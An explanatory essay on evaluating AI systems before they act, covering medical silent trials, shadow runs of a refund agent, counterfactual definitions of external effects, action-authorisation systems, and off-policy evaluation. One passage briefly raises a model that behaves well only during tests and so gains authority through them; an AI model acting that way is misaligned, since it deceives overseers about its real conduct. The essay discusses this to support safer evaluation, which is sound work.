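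Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that the Toronto team could have saved time by reviewing the differences between the two groups of patients before the silent trial. That is probably true of the file format, because running the model on a few dozen recent scans would have revealed a serious problem. But reviewing only the patients' characteristics would have pointed to age and side, which turned out to be nearly irrelevant.

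### What silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* looked for trials published from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met the reviewers' criteria. The trials overwhelmingly reported AUC and similar measures of accuracy, such as the share of positive predictions that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical facts at the site where it was running, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The reviewers also found relatively little about how staff would work with the model or what the people affected thought of it.

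The Toronto trial was broader than most in this respect. The researchers timed the software, which took less than a minute to produce a prediction, and surveyed 44 patients and families. About two thirds supported using AI in their care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with their doctor.

The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also concludes that the methods vary and are not standardised. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the scoping review's publication in *Nature Health*, an international project called CANAIRI is preparing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory. The guidance would need to come first, since a hospital could otherwise meet the requirement by reporting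 little more than an AUC.

Predictions are easy to check for some conditions and slow to check for others. Joshi and colleagues describe models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so they can check the model's predictions only for patients whose doctor ordered one. The disease is probably rarer among other patients, so a higher share of the model's warnings would be false alarms if it screened everyone who had an electrocardiogram.

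The same difficulty shaped a large silent run in Greater Manchester. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, such as a mass in the lung, to decide which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the radiologists' queue. For two months in 2024, the software silently processed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested at seven hospital trusts.

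Only about 1 percent of such X-rays show a detectable lung cancer, and following all the patients to identify those X-rays would have taken too long. The researchers therefore also ran the software on X-rays from 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer and compared three sets of abnormalities.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Past cancers flagged | X-rays flagged in the silent run |
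|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

They chose the set of 32. Compared with the set of 41, it missed 18 more of the 1,282 past cancers but put far fewer X-rays in the priority queue. The silent run was a good way to measure the size of that queue because it used the hospitals' actual mix of patients.

The estimate of how many cancers the software catches comes entirely from the past patients, not the silent run. The researchers included only past patients whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality, so the study can't show whether the software would find cancers that radiologists miss. Their estimate that 99.95 percent of the unflagged X-rays would be free of detectable lung cancer is high partly because they assumed that 99 percent of all the X-rays were free of it. Their estimate that the software would leave 79 percent of cancer-free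 X-rays unflagged is more reliable, since it changed by only about one percentage point when they varied the assumed cancer rate from 0.5 to 2 percent. The researchers include employees of Annalise.ai, which makes the software, and Sectra, whose platform ran it.

Length of stay is much easier to check, because it is known as soon as the patient goes home. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. For each of 1,052 heart patients admitted from January to June 2024, the model predicted either a short stay of one to three days or a longer one.

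The model was right 77.6 percent of the time in the silent run, compared with 88 percent in the earlier test on stored records. Rigny and colleagues' error rate thus nearly doubled, from 12 to 22 percent, and with this many patients the difference is too large to be chance, although they call the two results consistent. A change in the proportion of short and long stays doesn't explain the drop, because the model got worse at both. It recognised 70 percent of short stays, down from 79, and 82 percent of long ones, down from 91. The model may still be useful for planning beds, but a hospital should expect the lower accuracy.

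### When a silent model goes live

A randomised trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital shows that good predictions may achieve little by themselves. In *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, Walker, French and colleagues (2023) tested a model that predicts which young patients will develop a blood clot in hospital. The model calculated every patient's risk each day, and software randomly assigned each hospital stay to an intervention group or a control group. In the intervention group, a blood specialist reviewed high-risk patients and advised their doctors on whether to give a blood thinner. In the control group, nobody acted on the predictions, so this part of the study was in effect a silent trial.

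The model did well in the control group, where its AUC was 0.80 and 50 of the 58 patients who developed clots had been above the high-risk threshold. Walker and colleagues measured accuracy only in this group, because the advice could have changed outcomes in the other group.

The advice did not reduce clots. Clots occurred in 58 of 8,710 hospital stays in the control group (0.7 percent) and in 77 of 8,717 in the intervention group (0.9 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

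Most high-risk patients never received the treatment. The model identified 974 of them in the intervention group, but the specialists worked only on weekdays and reviewed 490. They ruled out treatment for 203, for reasons such as planned surgery or a risk of bleeding, and recommended it for the other 287. The patients' own doctors started it for 74, about a quarter of those. Even if the blood thinner had worked perfectly, treating 74 patients who each had a 5 to 10 percent risk of a clot would have prevented only about four to seven clots. Walker and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a reduction of about 35 clots.

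They blame the result chiefly on doctors' reluctance, and note that many doctors feared bleeding. The reluctance is understandable, since about 95 percent of the high-risk patients in the control group never developed a clot. But better compliance might not have been enough. Seven of the 74 treated patients still developed clots, and after adjustment for their higher predicted risk, the treated patients did not do clearly better or worse than the controls. Walker and colleagues suggest that the doses may have been too low for some patients.

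The Vanderbilt suicide model also went from a silent run to a randomised trial. In the silent run, it made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. Its AUC for suicide attempts fell from 0.90 in training to 0.80, and in the psychiatric setting it was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even in the highest-risk group, only about one prediction in 271 was followed by an attempt within 30 days.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) then tested two ways of showing the warning to clinicians in neurology clinics. The researchers used the silent results to set the threshold for a warning and to estimate how many patients would exceed it. Over six months, they randomly assigned 596 high-risk visits to a pop-up alert or a small notice in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42 percent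 of visits with the pop-up and 4 percent of visits with the notice.

The effect of the same model at the same threshold therefore differed tenfold depending on how the software displayed the warning. A silent run can't detect this difference, because it displays no warnings. Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the patient in 121 visits, but only 63 of those visits had an assessment in the notes.

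The trial shows that the pop-up changed what clinicians did, but not that it prevented harm. The researchers recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the following 30 days. At the rate in the silent run, 596 visits would lead to only about two attempts, so the trial was far too small to detect a reduction. It also had no randomised group without warnings. Clinicians documented an assessment in 22 percent of visits with the pop-up, compared with 8 percent of similar visits in the same clinics a year earlier, but other things may have changed in between.

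Live predictions have improved care in at least one large trial. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports on 20,506 cancer patients whose doctors received predictions of who was likely to die soon and prompts to talk to those patients about their wishes. The share of high-risk patients' visits that included such a conversation rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent, and the use of cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. The trial tested the predictions and prompts together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

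However, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review, finds that many AI early-warning systems have no effect on deaths and that only a handful of trials have tested them rigorously.

### Judging the model as an intervention

Joshi and colleagues argue that medical AI should be judged as an intervention, like a drug. A model helps patients only if it changes what clinicians do and the change improves the outcome. Researchers should therefore compare patients whose clinicians have the model with similar patients whose clinicians don't. By this standard, the clot model failed as the hospital used it, even though its predictions were good. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know what happens when doctors use it, so the test should include their decisions, even though the model doesn't control them. Walker and colleagues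 plan to work on getting doctors to accept the model's advice.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that an accurate model can also fail to help because its predictions come too late, repeat what clinicians already know or produce too many alerts. The same review points out that a model that is only slightly more accurate can be valuable if it improves a decision that matters. Counting how often clinicians follow a model doesn't show whether the model helps. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that frequent agreement may mean that clinicians trust the model too much.

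The main argument against requiring a randomised trial for every model is practical. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that trials are expensive and may not keep up with changes in the technology. They suggest learning more from earlier stages, for example by using silent trials to measure something closely related to the outcome that matters. They also recommend using past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had acted on the model, though these estimates rely on assumptions that may be false. In practice, trials are rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers studied 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

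After a silent trial, researchers can run a small live study in which clinicians see the model's output but still make the decisions themselves. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting such studies. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, places them fourth of six stages, between silent testing and a randomised trial. The studies should examine whether clinicians can use the model easily, how often they override it, whether they accept its mistakes without checking, and whether it disrupts their other work.

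An early live study could have been valuable for the clot model. If the specialists had first made 50 recommendations, doctors would probably have followed between 7 and 19 of them. Before enrolling more than 17,000 hospital stays, the researchers would have learned that most doctors wouldn't follow the advice, and could have asked them why. But 50 high-risk patients would have had only about three clots between them, so the study couldn't have shown whether following the advice prevents clots.

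## What counts as a real external effect

In the trial of the clot model, specialists used its predictions to advise doctors about one group of children. In the control group, the doctors would have given the same treatment whatever the model had predicted.

A model's output has an *external effect* if something outside the evaluation would have been different had the output's content been different. The evaluation consists of the candidate, its log and the people who use the log to judge the candidate. The refund customer, her bank account, the order record and the clerks who handle refunds are outside it.

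In the headphones example, the candidate refused the refund and the customer received $60. If the candidate had approved it, she would still have received $60, because the production system decided her case. The refusal therefore had no external effect. The general argument has two premises:

1. An output has an external effect only if something outside the evaluation depends on what the output said.
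2. In a true shadow run, the production system settles what happens outside the evaluation, whatever the candidate's output says.
3. Therefore, in a true shadow run, the candidate's output has no external effect.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Philosophers have raised problems with claims like the first, and the second can be false for a particular company's test.

### Does an effect require dependence?

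According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The definition of an external effect is similar, but it compares the actual output with a different output rather than with no output.

A payment can match the candidate's decision without depending on it. On 9,500 of the 10,000 requests, the candidate and production gave the same decision, so an approval in the candidate's log usually goes with a real payment. But both decisions result from the same customer's message. The test for dependence is to keep that message as it was and change only the candidate's decision. Production would still pay, so the payment does not depend on the candidate's decision. Lewis ruled out arguing that if the candidate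 had refused, the customer's case must have been weaker, and production would have refused too. He called this kind of reasoning backtracking.

An event can cause an effect that doesn't depend on it. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The woman fires and kills him, and the man holds his fire only because he sees her shoot. Her shot causes the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because the man would have fired if she hadn't. Lewis dealt with this by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on her shot, and the death depends on the bullet, since by then the man has decided not to fire.

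No such chain leads from a shadow output to a payment. The candidate model isn't even a backup, as the man was, because if the production model rejected a payment that the candidate approved, no one would be paid.

Cases where either of two causes would be enough are harder. Suppose the company connects both models to the payment software and pays if either one approves. When both approve, the company would still pay if the candidate's decision were changed, yet the candidate plainly has authority. Hitchcock (2007) notes in the *Philosophical Review* that many philosophers treat such cases as counterexamples to the claim that an effect must depend on its causes.

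The first premise must therefore vary production's decision as well. Let pay(P, C) be the amount the customer receives when production decides P and the candidate decides C. If approval from either is enough, pay(refuse, approve) is $60 and pay(refuse, refuse) is $0, so the candidate's decision matters whenever production refuses. In a shadow run, pay(P, approve) equals pay(P, refuse) for every P, so the candidate's decision cannot affect what the customer receives.

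The argument doesn't depend on Lewis being right about causation in general. *Metaphysics of Causation*, an introductory book, covers six approaches, including theories based on interventions and on physical processes, and concludes that none gives a complete analysis. But in a true shadow run, changing the candidate's output would not change the payment, and no physical process would connect the two, so the output has no effect on the payment under either of these theories.

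*Cordon*, the system that holds an agent's outgoing messages for checking, applies a similar idea in software. It links an event to a later one if information from the first influenced the second. By following these links, it can list every event that influenced a given side effect, however many steps back. A shadow output should not appear on the list for any side effect outside the evaluation. An engineer can check this in the records without imagining what a different output would have changed, but the records don't include anything that happens through tools the software can't observe.

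### Is the run really a shadow run?

The second premise is true by definition, because a run isn't a true shadow run if the candidate's output can change what happens to customers. The argument therefore can't show that any particular test is isolated. Even if an engineer sets a switch to "shadow", a shared cache or a working payment credential can still let the candidate's output affect customers.

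*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an *execution boundary* as the last point at which software can deny an action before it has an external effect. In a shadow run, the software denies every write at that point. But the specification can't guarantee that every route to an effect passes through the boundary, which Wu and colleagues say depends on how a company has built its system. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which tests they had believed were isolated reached real systems.

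The leak tests described earlier can detect effects of running the candidate at all. To test for effects of its decisions in particular, the company could reverse those decisions on a random sample of fictitious orders, keep the originals in a separate file, and check whether anything outside the log differs between the reversed orders and the other fictitious orders.

If a supposed shadow run pays a customer, the payment is a real external effect but not a *bounded real effect*, which requires the company to have set limits on scope, size, rate and duration beforehand. Such an accident is also poor evidence about the candidate, because nobody chose which customers it would affect or prepared to measure the result.

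### From proposal to verified effect

Even in a live system, a model's request for a refund isn't yet a refund. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, describes Praxa, his own software for running agents, which keeps track of how far an action has got. The states that matter for a single refund are these:

| State | What has happened to the $60 refund |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written a call to the refund tool |
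| Authorised | The software has checked the call and permitted it |
| Dispatched | The software has sent the request to the payment provider |
| Verified | A separate check of the payment records has found the refund |

Creadore calls the authorised state "admitted". Praxa admits an action only if it passes all seven checks, including who is asking, whether they have the necessary approval, whether money remains in the budget and whether anyone has revoked the permission. If one check fails, Praxa refuses the action, and no wording in a prompt can override the refusal. After dispatch, the action becomes verified, failed or uncertain. If the payment provider doesn't reply in time, a refund stays uncertain until a check of the records shows whether it went through. Promoting a model to live service is a separate process in Praxa, so a good test score alone can't activate a model.

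In a shadow run, the candidate's refund normally stays at the proposed stage. The company could run the authorisation checks on it without dispatching anything, to learn whether its own rules would have stopped a bad refund. This has no external effect as long as the checks don't reserve money from the live budget, because that could cause the software to reject another customer's refund.

Wu and colleagues divide authorisation further. A decision to allow an action is only a record, and the software must then issue a separate grant, which works once. In each of 100 trials with simulated money transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. Such a grant could stop a program from paying the same approved refund twice, but it doesn't show that the customer deserved the refund or that the money arrived.

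*Cordon* puts the decisive moment earlier than Praxa does. In its terms, an effect *commits* when it becomes durable or externally visible and the software can no longer undo it automatically. A change to a file commits when the software copies it from a private workspace to the real one. An external effect, such as an email or a payment request, commits when the software dispatches it.

Both choices make sense for their purposes. To prevent harm, a company should treat an email as a real effect as soon as it is sent, since nobody can reliably take it back. But the company needs the later check before claiming that a refund worked, because the customer's bank may reject the payment. In that case the request has still had a small external effect, since the provider has a record of it, but the customer hasn't received the money.

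Both papers describe systems that their authors built and tested themselves. Creadore reports that Praxa passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the program's parts. He reports no results from production and has not yet run the trials he planned to test whether Praxa prevents unauthorised effects under attack. *Cordon* reports a test on 45 risky tasks. An ordinary agent committed a forbidden effect in every task, and Cordon blocked all of these effects before they happened. But its developers designed the tasks, so the result doesn't show how often Cordon would fail on others. The distinctions between the states are useful however well either system performs.

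### Why an acknowledgement is not proof

When the refund tool sends a request, the payment provider usually replies with something like "accepted". The reply is good evidence that the provider received the request, but not that the customer got her money. Her card may have expired, or the provider's software may fail before it sends the payment.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains the problem using the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to another computer. These acknowledgements weren't much use to the sending programs, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. That computer could fail after receiving the message but before acting on it. Only the receiving program could confirm that it had done the job.

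Saltzer and colleagues solve this by checking the final result. After a file transfer, the receiving computer reads the new copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file. The sender compares that checksum with the original file's.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT. A network there checked data each time it travelled from one machine to the next, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one machine swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data within its own memory, where the network made no check. Over time this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to correct them by comparing them with old printouts.

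The equivalent check for a refund is to look for the payment in the provider's settlement records or the customer's account. Creadore requires something similar in Praxa, where the evidence must be more than a copy of the provider's reply. A missing reply is also weak evidence that the refund failed, because the provider may have paid just before the connection dropped. A program that tries again could then pay a second time.

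In a shadow run, the acknowledgement may be fake. If the company uses a stub that returns "success", the log will show a successful order for replacement headphones even though nobody sent any.

Even a check of the real records can mislead. Suppose the candidate proposes a $60 refund, the software blocks it, and an automatic check then looks for a $60 refund on the order. The check finds the one that production paid and marks the candidate's refund as verified. To avoid this, the check has to match each payment to the tool call that caused it, for example through a shared identifier.

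### Hard cases

Suppose a doctor in a silent trial happens to see a patient's hidden score of 0.9 on a colleague's screen and orders a scan. If she wouldn't have ordered it after seeing a score of 0.1, the score has had an external effect, even though the model has no authority.

Often nobody can say what she would have done. Lewis extended his definition to such cases by letting an event depend on a cause that made it much more likely, even if it might have happened anyway. If a high score raises the chance of a scan from 20 to 60 percent, a scan that follows depends on the score in this sense.

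*Cordon* counts any final output to a user as an effect, whether or not the user acts on it. This simpler rule also fits the definition, because the doctor is outside the evaluation and the output has changed what she knows. It is more practical for a trial, because researchers can find out who saw a score more easily than why a doctor ordered a scan. They can also report separately on the patients whose scores somebody saw.

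Drafts that a person approves also have external effects. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a "prepare-and-approve" agent, which prepares emails, records or bookings for a person to confirm. If the refund agent drafts an email offering $45 and a clerk approves it, the customer gets that offer. The clerk might have approved a $60 offer just as readily, so what the customer receives depends on the draft, even though the draft itself has no authority.

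Koch and Wellbrock also describe a "read-first" agent, which can search and write drafts but can't change the company's records. If clerks read its drafts before they decide, the drafts are advisory outputs, even though a company might call the agent read-only and assume that it has no effects.

Hiding an output can also affect people. A warning might have helped some of the patients who attempted suicide during the silent run at Vanderbilt. Any harm from the lack of a warning would be an effect of the researchers' decision to hide the scores, not of a score's value, because patients receive the same treatment whether their hidden score is high or low.

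Training another model on the shadow log creates a delayed effect. Suppose the company retrains its production model every night on all logged decisions, including the candidate's. The candidate's refusal on Monday could then make the production model more likely to refuse a similar request on Tuesday, so the second premise is false during the run. If the company instead uses the log to train a model it releases next year, the candidate's outputs have no external effect during the run but may have one later. A claim that a run has no external effects should therefore specify a period, and the company should keep the candidate's decisions out of the production model's training data for at least that long.

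Running the candidate costs money. At one cent per request, 10,000 requests cost $100 that the company would not have spent without the test. It would have spent the same amount if the candidate had approved every request it refused, so the cost is an effect of running the candidate, not of its decisions. This distinction is less clear for language models, which cost more to run when they write longer answers, but the extra cost still depends on the length of the answer rather than the decision. The company has to budget for these costs, but they are not evidence of how the candidate's decisions would affect customers.

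Requests that only read information can start real processes. *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, explains that a "safe" web request asks only to read, though the server may still log it or update its statistics. A safe request shouldn't, for example, place an order in an online shop, but the server's developers have to ensure that. *Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces an early web standard, which states that nobody can guarantee that a safe request has no side effects and that users aren't accountable for side effects they didn't request.

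The candidate can cause an external effect without being accountable for it. Suppose it looks up a parcel, and the courier's badly designed website opens a lost-parcel investigation whenever anyone views the tracking page. The candidate only requested information, but its tool call had an external effect because the investigation would not have been opened without it.

Strictly speaking, even a lookup that adds one to a visitor counter has an external effect. A classifier that receives copied requests can therefore run without any external effects, but an agent that chooses what to look up on live systems will nearly always have some trivial ones. The company can avoid them by giving the agent a snapshot of the data. Otherwise, it should state which effects it has examined and decided to accept.

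An agent can also gain new abilities without yet using them. In *AI Space Physics*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe an agent that installs a payment connector and obtains a credential for releasing software, but hasn't used either. Nothing outside has changed. They still count this as an "external effect", because a company that watches only for immediate effects could overlook steady growth in what the agent is able to do.

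They are right that someone should review such a change before it happens, but calling it an effect hides the difference between being able to pay someone and paying them. Their definition, which they acknowledge is deliberately broad, covers any change in an agent's tools, so removing the payment connector would also count as an external effect. A clearer definition would say that gaining a tool has an external effect only if it changes something outside the evaluation, such as the payment provider's list of authorised users. But a candidate with a working payment tool is no longer in a true shadow run, even before it uses the tool, because its next output could send money.

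### The log and the decision to release

Someone could object that shadow outputs change the world, because the company reads the log and then decides whether to release the candidate. If it does, real customers will get refunds they might not have got otherwise. On Lewis's account, causation passes along chains, so the shadow outputs would be among the causes of those refunds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that causation always passes along chains. But the connection is hard to dispute here, since the company ran the test to base its decision on the result.

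The objection is right that the log can influence decisions, but the definition deliberately excludes this influence. Any test that a company takes seriously influences a decision. If that influence counted as an external effect, an offline test on stored cases would have external effects too, and the term would no longer distinguish testing a model from using it.

A shadow output also influences the release decision only as evidence about the candidate, while a live output directly affects a customer's case. If the candidate had authority, its refusal would cost the headphones customer $60. In shadow deployment, the refusal is logged as one mark against the candidate, and the customer still gets her money.

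The mark given to a single output rarely changes the company's decision. In the earlier comparison, the candidate won the disputed requests by 300 to 200, for a test statistic of 20. If the candidate had got one of those 300 wrong, the statistic would have been 19.6, and the company would almost certainly have made the same decision. A single output can be decisive under a stricter rule, such as refusing to release any model that proposes a refund larger than the price of the order.

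Shadow outputs can influence the decision to release a model. This matters for safety, because a model that behaved well only during tests could gain authority through them. But that influence doesn't turn the outputs into decisions that anyone experienced. The 10,000 customers in the run never received the candidate's answers, so the company can't learn from those customers how they would have responded.

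## What stays unknown when outputs are not acted on

The headphones customer got her $60, so nobody knows what she would have done if the company had refused her. She might have complained, given up or bought from someone else next time. Shadowing more requests doesn't help, because every additional customer also gets only the production system's answer.

### One result for each possible decision

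Statisticians describe this problem using *potential outcomes*. Each case has one potential outcome for each possible decision, and an observer sees only the outcome of the decision actually made. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) writes Y_i(d) for the outcome of case i under decision d. Let Y be 1 if a refund case closes without a complaint and 0 if it doesn't. For the headphones customer, Y(approve) is 1, because production paid her and she was satisfied. The log doesn't contain Y(refuse), the outcome the candidate would have produced.

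D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Human loan officers had decided the past applications. If an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. But if an officer had refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check the model against.

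*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if a judge releases him.

D'Amour explains that the uncertainty about a lending model comes from the applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have approved. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants fall into this group. The model made 80 more mistakes on them than the officers did if all 80 would have defaulted, and 80 fewer if all would have repaid.

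Refused applicants might have repaid less often than approved applicants with the same income and credit history, because the officers may have noticed something that isn't in the records, such as an applicant who couldn't explain what the money was for. If so, assuming that both groups would have repaid equally often overstates the performance of a model that would have approved the refused applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for a model's performance in this situation. To get a single figure, it has to assume that refusals are as good as random among people with the same records, and that every kind of applicant sometimes gets approved.

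Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the guesswork by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose one loan officer approves 90 percent of applicants and another approves 70 percent, and both see similar applicants. The model can rank the loans that the lenient officer granted by risk and reject the riskiest until only 70 percent of that officer's applicants still have a loan. Every remaining loan has a repayment record, so the lender can compare the default rate on these loans with the stricter officer's. The refund company can't use this method because it has only one production system, and so has no decisions from a more lenient one.

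### Bounds for the refund company

The earlier comparison of the two refund systems relied on an expert's judgement. Suppose the company now wants to know how many cases close without a complaint.

| Requests | Number | Closed without complaint under production | Closed without complaint under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 9,500 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Different decisions | 500 | 350 | Unknown, from 0 to 500 |
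| Total | 10,000 | 9,150 (91.5%) | 8,800 to 9,300 (88% to 93%) |

The candidate could be anywhere from 3.5 percentage points worse than production to 1.5 points better. The range is five points wide because the systems disagree on 5 percent of requests. Another month of testing would measure the ends of the range more precisely but wouldn't narrow it.

The expert's judgments also don't show how many customers would have complained if the candidate's decisions had been acted on. She sided with the candidate on 300 of the 500 disputed requests, but customers often complain about a correct refusal and seldom complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

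The company can narrow the range by assuming that nobody complains about getting a refund. Suppose production approved 300 of the disputed requests and refused the other 200. The candidate would have approved those 200, so all of them would have closed without a complaint, and its score must be between 90 and 93 percent. To match production, it would need 150 of its 300 refusals to close without a complaint. Only 50 of production's 200 refusals did, so the candidate would probably do worse on this measure. But a program that approved everything would score very well on it, so the company shouldn't choose a model by complaints alone.

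These bounds also rely on an assumption that D'Amour states: the result of a case depends only on the decision made in that case, not on how anyone reached it or on the decisions in other cases.

Both parts of the assumption can fail for refunds. If production refuses a customer in one curt sentence and the candidate refuses with an explanation of the policy and an apology, she may complain about the first refusal but accept the second. If such differences in wording changed the result in up to 2 percent of the 9,500 cases where the systems agreed, or 190, the range would widen to 86.1 to 94.9 percent. Decisions can also affect other customers. A candidate that sends many replacements could empty the warehouse and delay someone whose request both systems handled the same way. The assumption is safer for a classifier that triggers a standard letter than for a language model that writes its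 own.

Even so, researchers can sometimes answer the question using bounds. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen set of hearings, the judges saw a recommendation from a risk formula based on the person's age and criminal history. The formula never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could still show that it would have classified people less accurately than the judges did, both on who would miss a court date and on who would commit a new violent crime.

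They could do this partly because judges were more lenient than the formula in most of the disagreements. In the hearings where judges didn't see the recommendation, they released 195 people without a deposit for whom the formula recommended cash bail, so the researchers could check how those people behaved. Judges required cash bail where the formula recommended against it in only 89 cases. A shadow run is similarly informative if most disagreements are cases where the candidate refuses something that production allows, and the harm from allowing it shows up later.

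### Reweighting the log

*Off-policy evaluation* is a set of methods that use the log of an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would do. These methods can partly make up for the missing outcomes, and they work best when the old system made some of its decisions at random.

A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the standard inverse-propensity estimate, which in slightly simpler notation is

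V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i)] × r_i

For each logged case i, x_i is the situation, a_i is the action the old system took and r_i is the result. μ is the old system's probability of taking that action, called the *propensity*, and π is the new system's probability of taking it. The formula gives a result more weight if the new system would have taken the action more often than the old one did.

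For example, suppose production randomly sends a replacement to 20 percent of customers with broken headphones and refunds the other 80 percent, while the candidate, whose outputs are not acted on, would always send a replacement. Out of 100 such requests, production sends 20 replacements, and 15 of those cases close without a complaint. Each replacement gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each refund 0/0.8 = 0. The estimated share of cases that would close without a complaint under the candidate is (15 × 5)/100 = 75 percent.

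This estimate is based on only 20 customers, so its margin of error is about 19 points either way. If production sent replacements to only 1 percent of customers, the log would probably contain about one such customer, who would count 100 times. A usable estimate would need far more requests.

The method fails if production never takes the candidate's action. Suppose the company's production system always makes the same decision on the same request. On the 9,500 agreements, both probabilities are 1, so each result gets a weight of 1. On the 500 disagreements, the candidate's probability of making production's decision is 0, so each result gets a weight of 0. This has the same effect as counting every untried decision as a failure, so the estimate is 8,800/10,000 = 88 percent, the bottom of the range in the table.

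*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that, in general, the error equals the average result that the new system would get from actions the old one never takes. For the refund candidate, the error is between zero and five points, which the company already knew from the bounds. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the two systems never agreed, the estimate would be zero however good the candidate was.

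Researchers have found ways around this for particular kinds of system. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) covers services that show users a list. Three items can appear in six orders, and a service that always shows the same order has no data on the other five. The paper's method uses users' click behaviour as a substitute for randomness in the service. A refund decision isn't a list, so this wouldn't help the company. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention earlier studies that use cut-off points. If production refuses refunds after 30 days, the company can compare customers who asked on day 30 with those who asked on day 31. It can then learn what refusing does near the limit, but little about what refusing would do for a purchase made yesterday.

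A production system based on a language model may already provide some randomness, because it sometimes gives different answers to the same request. The company could rerun it many times to estimate the probability of each decision. This can only work for broad choices, because the probability of any exact wording would be tiny. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates broad choices made by a health coach, namely which tool and which style of reply it chose. The researchers had to estimate the propensities (the probability of each choice) from the log, and they evaluated each turn of a conversation separately. They don't claim an unbiased estimate of how whole courses of coaching would turn out.

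Users' own choices are less useful than random assignment, because users have reasons for them. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines services where people choose between language models. If people take their hardest problems to the strongest model, its ratings may suffer and a weaker model may look better. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a randomised experiment, combined with replaying each model on stored inputs, is enough to recover the models' true values. The experiment can be small, and the large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise but isn't needed for a valid comparison. For the refund company, this suggests that a modest number of live decisions could be more informative than a very large shadow log.

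### When one step changes the next

So far each request has involved a single decision. An agent makes several in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. If the candidate orders the wrong headphones at step two, then at step three it faces a situation that never arose in production and that it may handle badly.

Research on *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions, has worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the model errs at a step when it is in a situation the expert would have reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected cost of the errors can grow with the square of T. For 50 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the bound is

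T²ε = 50² × 0.01 = 25 mistakes

The reasoning is roughly that there are 50 chances to make a first error, each with a 1 percent probability, and one error can spoil as many as 50 steps.

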